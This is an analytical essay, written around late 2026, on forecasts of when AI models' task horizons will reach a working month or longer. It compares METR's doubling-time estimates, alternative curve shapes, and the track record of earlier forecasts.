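Kwa and colleagues simulated when frontier models would reach a task horizon of 167 hours. For each source of error, they perturbed their data 10,000 times, refitted the trend and recorded the date. They resampled the tasks, the repeated runs and the AI models, and multiplied every human completion time by a random factor drawn from the observed spread. They also varied how they weighted tasks and the strength of regularisation in the curve fits.

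With these sources combined, the central estimate was mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. The paper's discussion gives the interval as mid-2028 to mid-2030, which matches that width, but its introduction gives the later end as mid-2031.

The tasks and the models probably contributed most. Weighting and regularisation hardly changed the fit, and neither did random timing noise. The published figures allow a rough estimate for the other two:

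- **Tasks.** METR's 95% interval for the doubling time, 166 to 240 days, corresponds to an 80% interval of about 180 to 229 days. Over the 7.5 doublings between the fitted line in April 2025 and 167 hours, that difference amounts to a year.
- **Models.** The line's standard error of four months in mid-2029 gives an 80% interval about ten months wide.

Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the two together come to about 16 months. Much of the rest may come from samples of unusually easy or hard tasks, which raise or lower the whole fitted line.

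Kwa and colleagues attribute most of their uncertainty to possible changes in the trend and to the possibility that the results don't apply to real work, neither of which the simulation includes. They expected training for agentic tasks, and eventually the automation of AI research, to speed growth up, and limits on computing power to slow it down. They also ran the simulation for the 2024–2025 trend alone. That put half of the probability in 2027 or even late 2026, but they had little confidence in the result because it used only seven models.

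### The extrapolation to July 2027

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues extrapolated the TH2 trend to a horizon of 200 hours in July 2027. Their doubling time implies that the trend line was at about 45 hours when they published, which agrees with the reports of a horizon of a working week. The line would reach 167 hours in mid-June 2027, about two years before the central date in the original simulation.

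Most of those two years come from growth that METR has already measured. The original line predicted a horizon of about six hours for November 2026, and 45 hours is 2.8 doublings more, which would have taken 19 months at the old rate. The remaining six months come from assuming that the last 1.9 doublings, from 45 to 167 hours, will take 3.6 months each instead of about seven.

If the line's current position is right, the TH2 interval for the doubling time puts the 200-hour horizon between April and October 2027. This range is half a year wide, compared with two years in the original simulation, even though the TH2 doubling time is proportionally less certain. The range is narrower because only about two doublings remained in November 2026, compared with 7.5 in 2025.

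The range from April to October does not account for any error in the 45-hour figure. If the long tasks take people half as long as METR assumed, the date would be 3.6 months later, and later still if the error also made the trend too steep. Like the original simulation, the range assumes steady growth and tasks that a program can check. It therefore estimates when AI models will reach a 200-hour horizon on tasks like those in TH2, and is only weak evidence of when they could do a month of work that depends on judgement.

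### Four trajectories that fit the same data

A straight line on a logarithmic chart is only one way to continue the trend. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fits an item-response model to the TH1.1 results and compares four ways the AI models' ability might change over time. In the item-response model, a task's difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes humans, so linear growth in ability means exponential growth in horizons.

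The four shapes were a straight line, a quadratic curve, a power law and an S-curve that levels off. Their scores for predicting left-out results differed by at most about six points, and their squared errors were nearly identical. The analysis also included a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. The data contained almost no information about when that date would be, because fitting the curve hardly changed the probabilities assigned in advance.

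The straight line gives a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1. The shapes differ much more in when they reach a horizon of one month, and differ most at 125 years:

| Shape of ability over time | One month (95% interval) | 125 years (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
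| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| S-curve | Almost never | Almost never |

The straight-line and quadratic fits give arrival dates that differ by ten months for a one-month task horizon and by 31 months for a 125-year horizon. The intervals are too narrow because the analysis treats the human completion times as exact, a limitation acknowledged in the analysis itself.

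These dates are not directly comparable with METR's, because they appear to use a calendar month of about 720 hours rather than a working month of 167 hours. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025. If the horizon doubled every 4.3 months from there, it would reach 167 hours in September 2027, a year before the date in the table, and 720 hours in June 2028, which is much closer to that date. With a working month, the straight line should reach one month around December 2027 and the two accelerating curves around May or June 2027.

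Kwa replied that METR has data going back to 2019 and that most of the alternative shapes would probably not fit the earlier trend. He expected a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law to fit best over the whole period. The analysis now includes a refit to all the data, and the four shapes again scored within about three points of one another. None of them fits well around the middle of 2024, where the trend visibly bends. The analysis does not include a fit with two straight lines that meet there, though its author would have liked to test one.

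The shape of the trend has little effect on arrival dates for nearby horizons but a large effect for distant ones. Suppose that the horizon starts at 45 hours with a doubling time of 3.6 months, and that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The horizon would reach 167 hours after 6.5 months, compared with 6.8 months if the doubling time stayed constant. It would reach 125 working years, or about 250,000 hours, after 26 months instead of 45. After 36 months the horizon would be infinite, because the shrinking doubling times add up to only 36 months.

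### The case for a hyperbolic curve

A hyperbola also reaches infinity at a finite date. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argues that a hyperbola fits better when AI models are compared with people instead of with a fixed success rate. A logistic curve fitted to METR's human attempts predicts that people would succeed at a month-long task only about 3% of the time, so the post questions why an AI model should have to succeed half the time to count as matching them.

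The post therefore measures the longest task at which a model is still more reliable than METR's human workers. Write the log-odds of success as α − β log t for the AI model and α_h − β_h log t for people, where β and β_h are the steepness of the two curves. The curves cross where

log t = (α − α_h)/(β − β_h)

AI models do better than humans on short tasks, but their success rate falls faster as tasks get longer. GPT-5, for example, was more reliable than METR's human workers on tasks of up to about 4.5 hours, nearly twice its 50% horizon. The formula for this crossing point divides by the difference between the model's steepness and the human value, so the crossing point becomes infinite if the two are equal. A 50% horizon, where log t = α/β, becomes infinite only if task length stops affecting the model's success.

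The post compares the curves with the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra unknowns (a hyperbola has three, an exponential two). The hyperbola scored better for the human-relative horizon and the exponential for METR's 50% horizon, so the comparison doesn't count against METR's choice of an exponential. The hyperbola put AI models ahead of METR's workers at every task length by about mid-2026, or in 2027 if better-motivated people would have done better on the longest tasks.

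The post warns that the comparison is sensitive to which models it includes, and it leaves out GPT-2 and GPT-3, which are outliers on this measure. A bigger problem is that the horizon in its title, 444 billion minutes (more than 800,000 years) for Claude Opus 4.5, would fall to 36 minutes if skilled people with good incentives were about twice as successful on the longest tasks. When two curves are almost parallel, a tiny change in either moves their crossing point a long way.

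The hyperbola also depends on steepness falling over time, which the data barely show. Even among OpenAI's models alone, the trend explained only about 30% of the variation in steepness. Extending that trend gave a date around 2029 instead of 2026. If all models share one steepness, as in the curves that predicted best in Barry's tests, then steepness is not approaching the human value and this argument for an infinite horizon fails.

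### METR's reasons for an exponential

METR uses an exponential mainly because it fitted the horizons from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR rejects an S-curve because growth has shown no sign of slowing. The early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so small changes in the data would greatly change the estimated ceiling.

The first reason is good evidence about the past, but that evidence predates most of the models behind the recent speed-up, and a fit over six years can't rule out a modest acceleration near the end. The second reason shows that nobody can estimate a ceiling from these data, but there may still be one.

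The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between two and 30 minutes is another reason to doubt any smooth curve. For example, if difficulty rose twice as fast between 45 and 167 hours as it did just before, steadily improving models would take almost 14 months, instead of seven, to get through those 1.9 doublings.

Faster AI research could have the opposite effect. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, infer from METR's report on Anthropic that AI is already making the company's progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, even in the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 was less than 4%. The TH2 doubling time may already include part of this speed-up, so multiplying the trend's slope by 1.7 could count some of it twice. But a constant doubling time assumes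 that AI's contribution will not grow further.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Several forecasts have now met later measurements. The table includes two projections made by continuing trend lines through the horizons available in April 2025:

| Forecast or projection | Horizon expected | Horizon measured |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* scenario, spring 2025 | 80% horizon of 4 hours at the end of 2025 | About 42 minutes |
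| Fast scenario for 2025 | 8 hours by August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Trend of all 12 models | 6 hours in November 2026 | About 40 hours |
| Trend of the 7 models since 2024 | 67 hours in November 2026 | About 40 hours |
| Cotra, January 2026 | 24 hours at the end of 2026 (15–40) | About 40 hours by November |
| Cotra, March 2026 | Over 100 hours at the end of 2026 | About 40 hours by November |

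The forecasts of very fast growth in 2025 failed. *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which AI development accelerates sharply, included an upward-bending curve of 80% horizons. A commenter replying to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, read about four hours off that curve for the end of 2025. GPT-5 had just scored 25 minutes, and the commenter doubted that any model that year would do eight times better, which none did. Kwa later reported a METR estimate of 42 minutes for what he took to be Claude Opus 4.5, 2.5 doublings short of the curve.

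Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research also thought there were reasonably good arguments for expecting very fast progress in 2025, because companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning. He said such progress might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5 fell 1.8 doublings short of that, and he concluded that progress had been somewhat, but not much, faster than before. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours about half a year after GPT-5.

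For 2026, the recent trend was a better guide than the long-run trend. The line through the seven recent models overestimated the November horizon by 0.7 doublings, while the line through twelve models underestimated it by 2.7. But nobody could have relied on the recent trend in advance, because changing its slope by two standard errors either way would have given forecasts from about 14 to 310 hours.

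Cotra made her January forecast when the best measured horizon was about five hours. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours by the end of the year, but she raised her median to 24 because growth might have sped up. Her 20th and 80th percentiles were 15 and 40 hours. In November, with a month of the forecast period left, METR reported a horizon of one working week, or about 40 hours, so her median was too low by at least 0.7 doublings.

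Cotra revised the forecast after seven weeks. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least once, and four of them reliably. She no longer thought it plausible that agents would fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months, and guessed that their time horizon would exceed 100 hours if anybody could measure it. To grow from 12 hours in February to 100 in December, the horizon would have to double every 3.5 months, which is almost the rate METR later found on TH2.

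The November figure doesn't settle whether her second forecast was too high. GPT-6 Astra, the model named in reports of a working-week horizon, was already out in September. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, now top the Epoch Capabilities Index. At 3.6 months per doubling, a model released at the end of December should have about twice the horizon of one from September, or 80 hours. That is below 100 hours, but the gap is much smaller than the measurement error.

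In early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of companies' computing budgets and could no longer expand so quickly. The TH2 results show no slowdown so far, but the predicted period has a year left.

Apart from the unsettled forecast of March 2026, the forecasts in the table missed by 0.7 to 2.7 doublings, in both directions. On the TH2 trend, errors of that size would move an arrival date by two and a half to ten months. The forecasts are too few, and too closely related, to give a reliable error rate. They also cover periods of only a few months to 19 months, so they don't test extrapolations to 2030.

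### When a horizon arrives, and which horizon matters

Each of these dates is for reaching a chosen horizon. Kwa and colleagues chose a working month for two reasons. First, the researcher Richard Ngo had argued that an AI able to outperform most knowledgeable people who had a month for the task would be better than people at writing large applications, founding startups and making scientific discoveries. Second, new employees start to become useful after about a month, so a model with that horizon might be able to learn a job as they do.

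Other targets are just as reasonable. Cotra suggests that a lower one might be enough, because large projects can be split up. Debugging one failing test is almost impossible to divide among several people, but a month-long project usually has parts that different people can do. If agents could consistently do 80-hour tasks, some of them might manage others and make progress on projects of any size. She doubts that this would work fully, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task.

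A higher target makes sense if reliability or knowledge of a particular workplace matters. Requiring 80% success raises the target about fivefold. METR's contractors work more slowly than maintainers, so a month of an experienced employee's work might correspond to five to 18 months on METR's scale. The 125-year horizon comes from the AI Futures Project. According to the Bayesian analysis, the project's forecasts use it as a threshold for fully automated coding.

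The table gives the dates for these targets if the 50% horizon was 45 hours in November 2026. The last column uses the ends of the TH2 interval for the doubling time:

| Target | Doublings to go | Date at 3.6 months | Dates at 2.1 and 4.9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 hours at 50% success | 0.8 | February 2027 | January – March 2027 |
| 167 hours at 50% | 1.9 | June 2027 | March – August 2027 |
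| 167 hours at 80% | 4.2 | February 2028 | August 2027 – August 2028 |
| Experienced employee's month at 50%, highest estimate | 6.1 | September 2028 | December 2027 – May 2029 |
| 125 working years at 50% | 12.4 | August 2030 | January 2029 – December 2031 |

For a 167-hour horizon, uncertainty about the doubling time spreads the arrival date over five months, or nine months if we include the long-run doubling time of seven months. If we keep the doubling time at 3.6 months and change the target horizon instead, the dates range over three and a half years, from February 2027 to August 2030. Without the 125-year target, the range is still 19 months.

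A threefold disagreement about which horizon matters can shift the arrival date by more than the whole published interval for the doubling time does. With n doublings to go, the TH2 interval spreads the date over n × (4.9 − 2.1) months, which is 5.3 months for a 167-hour horizon. Two targets that differ by a factor r are 3.6 × log₂ r months apart, which exceeds 5.3 months once r is above 2.8. The doubling time also matters greatly for distant targets. At 125 years, the interval alone spreads the date over almost three years.

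The success rate is especially hard to translate into a date because analysts disagree about what 80% success means. With a straight-line trend, the Bayesian analysis puts a one-month horizon in February 2029 if it means 80% success on tasks of typical difficulty, and in October 2030 if it means 80% averaged over all tasks of that length. The average is more useful to someone delegating a random task. But a statistician who works with METR also used the average and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's, while the Bayesian analysis got much shorter ones. He thinks this is probably because the Bayesian analysis's estimate of how much difficulty varies includes the noise in experts' time estimates.

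Data from real work are compatible with an even later date. Naam put OpenAI's internal 80% horizon at about 12 minutes in September 2026. It would have to double 9.7 times to reach 167 hours. That would happen in the summer of 2029 if internal horizons grew as fast as METR's, but not until about 2042 if they doubled only every 19 months, as OpenAI's own figures roughly suggest. Those figures are too uncertain for either date to be a good forecast, but the 13-year gap is far wider than any that reanalysis of METR's own data has produced.

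Testing models on whole pieces of work removes the need to choose a task length. Hong tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. Such a test can show when models become good enough for one workplace, but it doesn't provide a doubling time for predicting when that will happen.

Lifland and colleagues extrapolate several other measures to predict when an AI researcher will be good enough to replace a company's human research staff. The recent growth of "research taste", their term for skill in choosing and interpreting experiments, points to July or September 2027. Anthropic's figures for how much of its research is automated point to late 2027, and employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work point to mid-2028. These dates are within about a year of one another, but they don't independently confirm one another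 because they all depend on recent progress at a few companies continuing.
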